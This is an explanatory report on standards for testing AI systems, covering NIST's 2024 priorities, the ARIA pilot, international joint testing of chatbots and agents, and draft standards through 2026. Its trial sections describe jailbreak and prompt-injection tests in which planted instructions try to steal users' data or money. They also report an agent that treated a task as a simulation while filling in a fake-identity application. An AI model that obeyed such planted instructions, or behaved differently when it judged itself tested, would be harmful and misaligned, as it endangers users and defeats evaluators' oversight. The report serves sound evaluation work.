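# Standards for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI systems

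## What the four terms mean and what NIST asked for in 2024

Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) are how people find out whether an AI system does what it should. Medicine, manufacturing and nuclear energy have long had their own versions of these activities. AI developers have fewer shared practices, so two laboratories can examine the same chatbot, describe their work in the same words and still produce results that can't be compared. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce, has been trying to get companies, governments and outside testers to agree on common practices. In July 2024 it listed TEVV standards among the AI standards the world most urgently needed, but cautioned in the same document that parts of the subject might need more research first, including red-teaming, which means deliberately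 trying to make a system fail or break its rules.

### The four terms

People in AI use the four words loosely. The definitions here follow NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a draft standard on TEVV.

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to sort incoming patients by urgency. The hospital's specification requires the chatbot to answer within three seconds and, on 1,000 written cases, to pick the same urgency level as a panel of nurses at least 90% of the time. The chatbot matches the panel on 93% of the cases, and the hospital starts using it. Within a week, the nurses are re-sorting half the queue by hand because real patients don't write like the test cases. They type four misspelled words, leave out their chest pain because the question was about their arm, and give up at the sixth question.

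Evaluation means determining, by a clear and documented method, whether or how far something meets a set of criteria. It is the general term for everything the hospital and the vendor might do to judge the chatbot, including comparing three vendors or asking the nurses what they think.

Verification is evaluation against the specification. The vendor did this properly, and the chatbot met every requirement on the list. Validation is evaluation against the intended use, and nobody did it before the launch. NIST takes both definitions from ISO 9000, an international standard on quality management, and adds that validation requires knowledge that verification does not. The validator has to know who will use the system, where, and for what. AI developers often lack this knowledge because they seldom see how end users work, while end users know what they need but lack the developer's technical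 insight. Validation is harder still for a company that sells one general-purpose model to hospitals, banks and schools, because the model has no single intended use.

NIST uses "testing" more narrowly than most people do, to mean a strictly specified, repeatable procedure that determines one or more measurable characteristics. Scoring the chatbot on the 1,000 cases is a test, and so is flooding it with queries to see how it performs under load. Sitting beside patients while they use it is evaluation but not testing, and in this example it would have caught the problem.

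### Validity and reliability

The hospital's 93% figure was accurate but misleading, partly because the test lacked construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept its designers had in mind. The hospital cared about safe triage, but the 1,000 cases tested how well the chatbot could classify a finished summary, which is a different skill from drawing the story out of a frightened person. NIST describes a similar mistake in security work, where an organisation sets out to assess a whole AI system but examines only the model and not the infrastructure around it.

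External validity is the degree to which a test's results hold in real use. Suppose the hospital replaces the written cases with actors who play patients, and the chatbot does well. The test now measures the right skill, but if all the actors are fluent young adults, the result may not hold for elderly patients.

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a test under the same conditions gives the same result. Chatbots usually generate answers with some randomness, so the vendor's 93% might fall to 89% on a second run, turning a pass into a fail. Even a perfectly reliable test is worthless if it measures the wrong thing.

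Improving one of these qualities can damage another. NIST notes that when evaluators simplify a concept, they may get more repeatable results but learn less about the system, which reduces validity. For example, the share of exact matches with the nurses is easy to reproduce. Asking a panel of doctors whether each conversation was safe comes closer to what the hospital wants to know, but two panels will disagree more often than two runs of a script.

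Every method leaves some uncertainty. NIST's outline treats formal verification (a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) as generally infeasible for large models. Many findings are tendencies or likelihoods, and they go out of date as the system or its surroundings change.

### How a standard comes about

A standard here means a document, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) uses this international definition. Companies mostly adopt standards voluntarily, though governments can build them into regulation. The European Union goes furthest in doing so. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard, which a committee writes so that a law can refer to it, is legally presumed to comply with that law.

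The main international committee for AI standards that apply across industries is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its members are national standards bodies, each of which relies on a domestic committee. The private sector leads the American committee, INCITS/AI. In many other countries, the government plays a larger part and may pay for the national delegation or direct people to write particular standards.

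To start a new standard, someone brings a text to INCITS/AI, which may propose it to SC 42 as a new project. If SC 42 accepts it, experts from the member countries revise the text through successive drafts, and the national bodies comment and vote. The codes in SC 42's project numbers show the stage each text has reached: AWI for an approved work item, CD for a committee draft, DIS for a draft international standard, and FDIS for the final draft. NIST can start this process with a "zero draft", a preliminary standard that it writes with public input and gives to INCITS/AI. After that, NIST expects to have no more influence over the text than a typical contributor.

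Standards also differ in whether they specify steps or results. A process standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for managing AI within an organisation, sets out steps to follow. For the triage chatbot, it might require the vendor to keep a list of risks, put a named person in charge of each, and review the list every quarter. A performance-based standard might instead require that the chatbot miss no more than one emergency in 500, and leave the vendor free to decide how to achieve that. NIST favours performance-based standards for their flexibility. But unlike process standards, they need an agreed way to measure the result. Otherwise, the vendor could meet the limit by testing the chatbot only on emergencies that are easy to recognise.

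SC 42 had produced few such measures when NIST took stock in June 2024. Of its 28 published projects, 3 focused on measurement, and of the 33 in progress, 4 did. Most of the rest dealt with concepts and governance. No project covered the measurement of what deployed AI systems do to society. (SC 42's series on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119, came later.)

### NIST, CAISI and the International Network

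NIST's work in this area began in the late 1960s with automated fingerprint identification, and the agency has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems, according to its *SI measurement and evaluation*. Most of these evaluations measured accuracy and robustness.

NIST has a separate centre for advanced commercial models, which started as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By 28 October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described as "recently renamed". The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of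 capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also works with NIST staff to help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

The newest name includes "Super Intelligence" because of Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they had written "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the new term keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old wording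 for now. "SI" in the title of a federal document therefore does not necessarily refer to anything superhuman. For example, NIST now describes the fingerprint work of the 1960s as SI measurement on its web page.

Agencies have followed the order unevenly. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports both terms on the websites of several departments, sometimes on the same page. The more serious worry for standards, raised by Wiley Rein, is that federal terms may diverge from those in international industry standards.

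CAISI's foreign counterparts belong to a network that has also changed its name. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with a mission statement. Its founding members were government institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) noted the missing word, which had been dropped from CAISI's own name six months earlier. The members described the change as a new focus on their long-term priorities, especially joint work on testing and evaluation methods.

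### What NIST put first in July 2024

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to plan how the United States would promote AI standards around the world. NIST collected more than 65 comments, published a draft in April 2024, received 57 more comments on that, and approved the final plan on 25 July 2024. Its number is NIST AI 100-5. To decide which subjects should come first, NIST used four criteria:

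- Experts and other interested parties have identified a well-defined and widely recognised need for an international standard.
- Worldwide involvement would make the standard quicker, better, more relevant or more widely adopted.
- Having the standard soon would add a lot to its effect, for instance because other standards could build on it.
- The scientific groundwork exists, or researchers can strengthen it enough to support a technically robust standard.

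NIST applied these by judgement, without scores. It also acknowledged that the field still needed a rigorous way to assess whether a topic was ready, and that the ranking might have to change.

The first tier, "urgently needed and ready for standardization", had eight topics: terminology, measurement (which includes TEVV), ways of tracing the origins of digital content, risk management, security and privacy, transparency about systems and data, training-data practices, and plans for responding to incidents. The second tier held topics that needed more scientific work or maturity before anyone could write a standard. These were the measurement of AI's resource consumption, conformity assessment (checking that a product or organisation meets a standard) and datasets for testing. The third tier held topics that needed significant foundational work, including techniques for explaining a model's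 outputs and ways of dividing decisions between people and AI.

The title of the first tier is stronger than what NIST claimed for the topics in it. A topic got in if existing science gave a strong basis for standards on at least one of its parts. The less mature parts came along with it, for ease of presentation. In the case of TEVV the split was this:

| Part of the subject | NIST's judgement, July 2024 |
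| --- | --- |
| Cross-cutting methods, such as demonstrating construct validity | Strong basis for standards |
| Testing for bias and unfairness | Strong basis for standards |
| Some protocols, such as red-teaming and evaluating effects on people in realistic settings | May need further work |
| Some measurements, such as how effective and robust mitigations are | May need further work |
| Which approaches work best for some kinds of risk, such as risks to safety or to the integrity of information | May need further work |
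| Datasets for testing | Second tier: people must first agree on what to test and how |
| Conformity assessment | Second tier: it needs a finished standard to check against |

The "may" means that NIST did not declare red-teaming unfit for a standard, and it recommended accelerated study of everything in the middle three rows. The 2024 plan also listed "red-teaming" among the terms that needed clearer agreement. A year later, NIST still found that people in AI used the word in ways that conflicted with one another and with its use in other fields.

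NIST's main reason for pressing ahead anyway was that performance-based standards cannot exist without agreed metrics, which TEVV standards would supply. With those metrics, people can define what counts as an effective mitigation, meaning a measure that actually reduces a risk. Suppose the triage vendor adds a filter to block dangerous advice. Without an agreed test, the vendor, the hospital and a regulator can disagree about whether the filter works and have no way to settle it. NIST argued that until metrics exist, people have to rely more on process-oriented frameworks, including its own voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023.

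However, the benefit NIST suggested depended on some of the least mature parts of the subject. Identifying effective mitigations requires measuring their effectiveness, and NIST listed some of those measurements among the things that might need more work. The more established parts would help the hospital judge whether a test was any good, or whether the chatbot treated some groups of patients worse than others, but they would not be enough to show that the filter worked.

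NIST warned that standards written ahead of the science may prove "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". Companies will probably ignore such standards if they are voluntary. If companies adopt them, or a government makes them compulsory, they can hold back innovation with little or no benefit. In the triage case, for example, a committee in a hurry might have turned the 1,000 written cases into the standard test. Every vendor would then have tuned its chatbot to those cases, and hospitals would have bought certified products that failed in the waiting room.

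Waiting also has drawbacks. In the same plan, NIST wrote that a standard is useless if the technology has moved on before it is published, and that existing procedures may well struggle to keep pace with AI. A late standard can also fail because the dominant companies have already built their infrastructure and market power. As a compromise, NIST suggested publishing guidelines and technical reports first. These are quicker to produce and less prescriptive, though they usually have less consensus behind them, and a committee can later turn them into a standard.

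The change of administration in January 2025 did not alter this assessment. NIST published a new edition of the plan that April, and *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) records only "minor editorial updates".

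## Trials of shared testing methods, 2024 to 2025

NIST and the International Network each ran red-teaming and realistic tests to a common plan to see where the tests failed, which was one way to settle NIST's 2024 doubts about these methods. NIST invited organisations to submit chatbots and put the chatbots through the same three kinds of test. The International Network had government institutes in several countries examine the same models, then compared their methods and results.

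### ARIA's three levels and three scenarios

NIST launched its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme on 28 May 2024 with a pilot that covered only large language models, the consultancy ML Strategies reported. In its plan for the pilot, NIST argued that testing a system in isolation from its real surroundings makes it hard to anticipate how the system will fail there. Mark Przybocki of NIST said in GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can reveal good and bad effects that nobody knew about in advance. Five organisations took part and submitted seven applications, according to the pilot report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, which NIST issued in November 2025 as NIST AI 700-2.

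The pilot had three levels of testing. Model testing used a fixed list of prompts. In red-teaming, people tried to break the application's guardrails, the rules about what it may tell a user. In field testing, people used the application for an ordinary purpose, exchanged messages with it until they had what they needed, and then filled in a questionnaire. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a paper on ARIA's scoring method, reports that the pilot collected the views of 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

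NIST wrote three scenarios, each of which stood in for a more serious risk:

- **TV Spoilers.** The application discusses a series without giving away the plot. This stands in for guarding privileged content, such as personal, proprietary or dangerous information.
- **Meal Planner.** The application suggests food that fits the user's dietary restrictions and preferences. This stands in for risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias.
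- **Pathfinder.** The application helps to plan a trip. This stands in for the risk that a model confidently states falsehoods. NIST's example for red teamers was driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

An application could violate a guardrail by releasing information it should withhold or by refusing to share what it should, so a chatbot that refused to discuss television at all would also fail.

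The stand-ins make testing safer, since a successful red teamer learns only the ending of a sitcom. But they weaken construct validity. No scenario involved real private data or real discrimination, so the pilot couldn't show whether a chatbot that withholds plot spoilers would also protect medical records.

Seven annotators then made 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues. Of these annotations, 964 were risk assessments, in which the main question was whether the application had violated a guardrail. The uncalibrated answers were 185 yes, 445 no and 111 unable to determine. In the other 223 cases, an earlier answer had made the question moot. Annotators who reached the question could not answer it about 15% of the time, even though they had the dialogue in front of them and the rules were as simple as "no spoilers".

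NIST also published calibrated answers, of which 49 were yes and 218 were no. Amironesei's *The Role of Annotation in ARIA* describes calibration as one stage of a larger process. Trained annotators applied the scheme and gave feedback to refine it, and a second level of review then checked quality. The calibrated set is much smaller and has no undecided answers, so the difference between the two sets does not measure the effect of calibration.

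### The Contextual Robustness Index

NIST built the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx) to turn all this into a score. NIST's *ARIA Design Document* describes the index as a measure of whether an application stays robust and trustworthy across the contexts where people use it. The pilot version covered only validity and reliability. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk.

CoRIx is a tree. Individual answers sit at the bottom, and each level summarises the one below. The meal planner, which ran on a fine-tuned open-source model, shows how the numbers travel upwards:

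| Part of the tree | What goes in | Summary | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model testing | Five annotation items: 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24, 5.95 | Mean | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | Annotators 3.74, red teamers 3.05 | Mean | 3.39 |
| Field testing | Annotators 3.56, field testers 2.03 | Mean | 2.80 |
| Overall | 6.30, 3.39, 2.80 | Maximum | 6.30 |

This matches the method Greenberg and colleagues state, which uses the maximum at the top, means below it, and medians in parts of field testing. Recalculating the meal planner's scores shows that the median applies to the field testers' questionnaire answers and the mean to the annotators' labels.

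Taking the average at the top of the tree instead of the maximum would have given 4.16 rather than 6.30. There is good reason to use the maximum, because a dangerous result at one level should not be hidden by good results at the other two. But it also lets one weak test determine the whole score, which may have happened here. The model test for meal planning consisted of eight prompts, nearly all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July (for a vegetarian, for a coeliac patient, for under $50, "the more raw, the better"). Greenberg and colleagues warn that the high scores came from small samples and passed straight up the tree.

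Answers from the field testers, who were planning their own meals, gave a risk of only 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the users may have missed faults that the annotators spotted, the model may perform poorly on single scripted prompts, or the prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals. Each would need a different remedy, and the pilot's results don't show which applies.

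Lower down the tree, the annotators' scores for low-value information were nearly identical across the three applications in the published results, even though the applications used different models and did different jobs. In red-teaming, all three scored 4.69. In field testing, one scored 7.41 and the other two scored 7.42. Only 65 of the 1,582 annotations fell into the category that includes this item, so the similarity may be due more to sparse data than to the chatbots.

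NIST rules out comparing the applications because each did a different task and the index does not yet account for measurement uncertainty. NIST matched the questions to the concept of validity only after testing, and wants to do this at the design stage in future. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that ARIA is not designed for oversight or certification. In September 2026, NIST published a follow-up, a planning manual that sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation.

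### One model and three institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began by examining whether three competent teams would get the same score on a familiar test. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on public benchmarks. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the institutes knew some of these benchmarks were too easy to reveal much about a modern model, but they were studying the testing process.

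The three teams' first results on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, differed by more than 5 percentage points. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and two had used the same eight examples. After sharing code and reading the transcripts together, they traced the gap to token limits (caps on the length of the model's answer) and to the scripts that extract the final answer from its text. Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US.

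The teams also got different scores on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The UK scored 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the US 82.7 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The teams had deliberately varied their prompts for this test. The US team spent extra time refining detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, while the other two used basic instructions without step-by-step reasoning.

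Debugging could not close this gap because the gap came from a choice about what to measure. A model does better with carefully tuned instructions than without them, so a tester has to decide which performance matters. When testing for a dangerous capability, it is presumably the best performance an attacker could get, while for a product it may be what an ordinary customer sees. The institutes partly addressed this by reporting a range of scores across prompting strategies and documenting their choices. They also discussed registering an experiment's design before running it.

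In a third test, the US institute ran the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, possibly in part because the worked examples were all in English. The next exercise addressed the problem of language.

### Ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The United States, which had helped to lead the first exercise, did not take part in the second or third. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) presented the work in Paris in February 2025, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

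The English test had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (prompting a model to break its rules). The institutes translated all or part of it into nine other languages, which produced more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), on these. A third model graded the answers, and then people at the institutes graded them again in their own languages. The human grade counted when it differed from the model's.

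On average, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, and they did worst on jailbreaking. Vij and colleagues call these results indicative and are more interested in problems with the measurements.

Translation changed what some prompts tested. One prompt concerned infringing the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Cantonese annotator was judging by Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so the request was harmless. The models also often replied in the wrong language. One answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% entirely in Mandarin. Some answers passed because the model hadn't understood the question. In one French prompt, the model had instructions to avoid space travel and then had to decode a cipher about the first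 crewed Moon landing. It misread the cipher as a question about the world's largest country, and so obeyed its instructions by accident.

The automated grader and human annotators disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. In the most common type of disagreement, the grader accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help. For example, a user had a lock of hair from a named man at a given address and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what condition the hair must be in and recommended talking to a lawyer. The grader accepted this answer because of the warning, but the human annotator thought the tone and detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

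An overall rate of disagreement understates this problem. On one set of 400 Japanese answers, the grader and the annotators disagreed about acceptability only 40 times, or 10%. But all 40 disagreements were over answers that the annotators found unacceptable and the grader accepted. The annotators found 81 answers unacceptable in total, so the grader missed about half of them. The annotators could see the grader's verdicts while they worked, which might have increased their agreement with the grader.

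Human annotators' judgments also varied. A French and an English annotator read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French one thought they were detailed enough to act on. In Korea, one reviewer changed their verdict on a second reading. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers rather than to annotators' subjectivity.

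### Agents

The third exercise, in 2025, had the same nine participants and moved on to agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two strands of work. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity.

The fraud and leakage strand had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file or web page that the agent opened contained a planted instruction to steal the user's data or money. The remaining tasks were innocent but easy to mishandle, for instance because two people in the address book had the same name. All the tools were simulated, so no real money or data was at risk.

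The larger of the two agents passed 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. It is hard to tell what these figures mean, because an agent that attempted an innocent task but failed for technical reasons could be given a "fail" for safety. Execution failures affected about 30% of the innocent tasks in English. An agent could also pass because it lacked skill. The smaller agent resisted planted instructions better in Farsi than in English, and the Canadian team that studied the Farsi results suspected that it was just worse at following them in Farsi. The team expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language. The French team concluded that a single pass rate across such different situations is extremely hard to interpret, and recommended a separate rate for each.

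Translating tools also caused problems. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching code, the tool could fail, which worsened the agent's result.

This time the institutes used two automated graders and kept the graders' verdicts off the annotators' main sheet. One grader disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The graders were usually too lenient, but in the Japanese team's analysis of English leakage tasks with planted instructions, a grader passed one agent 28% of the time, while people passed it 84%.

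For the cybersecurity strand, the British, Australian and EU teams ran two open models, called E and F, on 119 hacking puzzles and varied one setting at a time. (For the harder 40 puzzles, they used software from CAISI.) The effects were uneven:

| What the teams varied | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Wording of the agent's instructions | No significant effect |
| Removing one of the main tools | No significant effect |
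| Temperature, which controls randomness | Higher settings hurt Model E but barely affected Model F |
| Token limit, doubled from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Number of attempts | Uncertainty fell up to about five attempts, then levelled off |

The detailed analysis by Seah and colleagues finds the temperature-related decline in Model E, but their list of key findings attributes it to Model F. This discrepancy shows how easily errors can arise when lessons are turned into guidance.

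Results on individual puzzles often varied between attempts. Of the 79 puzzles in the easier set, Model F solved 45 on some of its ten attempts but not on others, and Model E did the same on 39. With a single run, each of these would have been recorded as either solved or unsolved. The main results on languages, fraud and leaks come from single runs.

Testers' errors caused some of the failures. One puzzle's instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another puzzle required a download that the test machine couldn't reach. A keyword search found signs of such errors in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. Agents could often have worked around them, so the errors don't explain all of those failures, but the scores may still understate what the models could do.

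### How ready red-teaming and realistic testing were

None of these trials produced a red-teaming score that another team could use as a pass mark, partly because scores depend heavily on the choice of attacks. In the French part of the language exercise, both models safely handled more than 90% of "token smuggling" attempts, but only about 20% of attacks that manipulated the format of the output. Two honest red teams could therefore report opposite results for the same model. Scores also depend on the language. The Japanese team found that attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. These prompts came from a fixed list, whereas ARIA's red teamers made up their own attacks and themselves reported how many they had tried and how many had worked. ARIA's method is closer to what real attackers do but harder to repeat.

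Realistic testing was no further along. ARIA came closest to ordinary use, with 19 field testers. The agent exercise was larger but took place in a simulation, and the agents sometimes identified it as one. One agent filled in an application for a US social security number under a fake identity, then described the task as an exercise and advised using such simulations responsibly. If an agent behaves differently when it treats a task as simulated, its score may not predict its behavior in deployment. Some planted instructions also failed because the agent copied them as ordinary text. These failures may be due as much to unrealistic attacks as to safe agents.

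The trials gave a standards committee something to work with, mostly on how to conduct tests. A standard could already require testers to record their prompts and settings, repeat their runs, read the transcripts, check graders' scores against human judgments and make sure that every task can be solved. It could not yet specify which attacks a chatbot must withstand, or how many ordinary users must try it before it can be called safe.

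## Drafting formal standards, 2025 to 2026

While the trials were still running, two groups began writing TEVV standards. NIST planned a general framework that it would hand to the American standards committee. SC 42 worked with SC 7, the ISO and IEC subcommittee for software engineering, on ISO/IEC 42119, a series about testing AI. The first part of the series was published by November 2025. NIST's framework was still an outline in July 2026.

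### The zero-draft route

NIST announced its Zero Drafts project in March 2025 in response to two complaints: AI standards take too long, and too few kinds of people help to write them. These are hard to fix together, since every extra participant is another person who has to agree. NIST decided to collect the wider range of opinions before the formal process starts, and then to give the committee a text that is as complete as possible. The route has five steps:

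1. NIST proposes topics and asks the public which should come first and how much each should cover.
2. For each topic it selects, NIST publishes a concept paper or outline.
3. People comment by email or at listening sessions hosted by outside organisations.
4. NIST writes a full draft and revises it after further rounds of comment.
5. NIST submits the result to INCITS/AI, which may take it to SC 42 for the usual revisions and votes.

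NIST proposed four topics and chose two, TEVV and the public documentation of datasets and models. It set aside the other two, a map of terms for AI systems and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content.

Commenting is much easier than joining a committee, and NIST accepts even a bulleted list of concerns. But the committees can remove anything NIST puts in, and many of the people who asked for it won't be in the room. Nobody knows yet whether the route saves time, because by the end of July 2026 NIST had not finished a zero draft on either topic. (In January 2026 NIST published a report on ways to measure the effects of AI standards, but a standard has to exist before anyone can measure its effects.)

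### The TEVV outline

NIST released the outline on 29 July 2025, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), and asked for comments by 12 September. The layout follows ISO/IEC conventions:

| Part | Planned contents |
| --- | --- |
| Clause 1 | Scope, which covers every sector and type of AI system |
| Clause 2 | References to existing ISO documents |
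| Clause 3 | Definitions, including the four terms, validity and reliability |
| Clause 4 | How the concepts relate, what each activity requires, and its limits |
| Clause 5 | What an organisation needs in place, such as clear objectives, a budget and independent assessors |
| Appendix 1 | Worked examples |
| Appendix 2 | An incomplete catalogue of methods, with their strengths and weaknesses |

NIST does not plan to prescribe specific tests. It argues that the field is changing too fast for that and gives several reasons why AI is hard to test with a fixed procedure.

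Engineers usually test complicated software by checking each unit and then checking that the units work together. This is hard with AI because nobody can readily analyse what happens inside a large model, and its unpredictable behaviour can disrupt any software that depends on it. The triage vendor might show that the model, the symptom database and the booking screen each work, but the hospital still wouldn't know what happens when a confused patient leads the model to look up the wrong symptom.

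Many results are also only probabilistic. Suppose the chatbot must miss no more than one emergency in 500. Even if it missed none, the vendor would have to test it on about 1,500 emergencies to claim with 95% confidence that it met the limit. Those cases would also have to resemble the hospital's real patients. Nine languages, forty common complaints and five age groups make 1,800 combinations, so at least 300 would go untested.

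Findings also go out of date, especially when a system continues to learn after release. Evaluators can't turn every goal into a test. According to NIST, TEVV may never fully settle heavily debated questions, such as some about ethical behaviour. For a goal like user satisfaction, an evaluator can leave the concept abstract and survey people about it, but this may cost more and give less precise results.

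These are good reasons not to prescribe a list of tests, but weaker reasons to say so little about how to run a test. The International Network's trials had already produced specific advice on running tests, and none of it requires examining a model's internals. In its outline, NIST asks evaluators to document what they could not measure, how uncertain their results are and why they made their choices. Such records might have helped the three institutes explain why their scores differed on the same primary-school maths test, but would not have prevented the difference. NIST put more specific advice on benchmarks in a separate guide, AI 800-2.

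### What the commenters wanted

TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) sent letters to NIST on the same day. All eight of the Chamber's requests also appear in TechNet's longer letter, so the two letters are better read as one opinion.

Both want NIST to move red-teaming from the appendix into the core of the standard, and TechNet wants it to be more than optional for high-risk systems. They also ask for guidance on "purple teaming", in which defenders work with attackers and fix weaknesses as the attackers find them. Their other requests include guidance on agents, monitoring after release, checks on suppliers, and a common scale for the severity of flaws. TechNet suggests adapting the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software vulnerabilities.

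TechNet praises NIST for not prescribing methods, but asks for a standard library of metrics, each with a mathematical definition. Organisations would choose the metrics that suit them, and buyers could compare vendors on the results. These two aims conflict because vendors may choose different metrics. If one triage vendor reports missed emergencies and another reports agreement with nurses, a hospital can't compare them, however precisely the library defines each measure.

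Hugging Face (2025), which hosts more than 2 million public models, also likes the lack of prescribed methods. It mainly objects that TEVV is only one approach to evaluation, alongside benchmarking, exploratory testing, studies of real-world impact and others. The disagreement is partly about words, because NIST already uses "evaluation" as the general term and treats benchmarking as one method. Hugging Face's more substantial request is for a section on measurement science, drawn from psychology and the social sciences, with accepted thresholds for validity and reliability.

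Hugging Face also wants the standard to address contamination, which happens when test questions leak into a model's training data. It cites a finding that about 3% of benchmark questions can be retrieved from public sources, and that performance drops by 15% without the leak. The 15% presumably applies to the leaked questions, since getting all of them wrong would lower the overall score by at most 3 percentage points.

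The commenters disagree most sharply over test data. TechNet suggests that AI providers share their data and test sets to build a common catalogue. Hugging Face wants tests that change over time, or that use only material newer than the model's training data, because questions lose their value once models have trained on them. A public catalogue would make testing cheaper for small organisations, which Hugging Face also wants, but the tests would lose their value sooner. The commenters also have different priorities. TechNet and the Chamber put red-teaming first, while Hugging Face gives more space to whether a test measures what it should.

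### The state of the draft in 2026

On 29 May 2026 NIST announced a task group for the TEVV zero draft, one of six in its renamed AI Consortium, which began in 2023 with more than 280 organisations. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* gave August 2026 as the expected date for work to resume in earnest. Individuals can't join, and members must sign a research agreement that limits their public statements about the consortium to a set paragraph. These restrictions are odd for a project meant to broaden participation, though anyone can still email comments.

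NIST released the documentation draft first, in July 2026, with comments open until 16 September (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation*, 2026). It contains templates and guidance for describing datasets and models, which are presumably easier to agree on than a theory of evaluation. In the presentation *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, said staff were working to turn the outlines and feedback into concrete text. On 30 July 2026, a year and a day after the TEVV outline appeared, NIST's project page still had no fuller TEVV draft.

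### TEVV-Athlon

A week later NIST published a different framework, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), for public comment. It is numbered NIST AI 200-2, which the 2024 plan had cited as forthcoming. The framework is a method for designing an evaluation around one organisation's needs. Comments were open from 7 August to 6 October 2026, and NIST's first question to commenters was about its definitions of the four TEVV terms.

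A TEVV-Athlon puts an AI system through a set of "Events" and "Tools". These produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages. For the triage chatbot, they might go like this:

- **Articulate and organise.** The hospital decides what it wants to know: can the chatbot run overnight with one nurse on duty?
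- **Define and construct.** It chooses Blocks on missed emergencies and the nurse's workload. For Events, it plans an evening with actors and a week in which the chatbot's decisions are recorded but not used. Its Tools are a log and a questionnaire.
- **Apply and measure.** It runs the Events and collects the data.
- **Synthesise and interrogate.** It finds that the chatbot missed no emergencies but sent so many healthy people to the nurse that the queue doubled. It decides to use the chatbot only in the daytime.

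Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, reports that the draft cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. NIST therefore recommends several complementary methods, including tests in real conditions. Marks welcomes the lack of a universal list of tests but worries that companies will still turn the framework into a checklist. He advises managers to ask what an evaluation left out before they rely on it.

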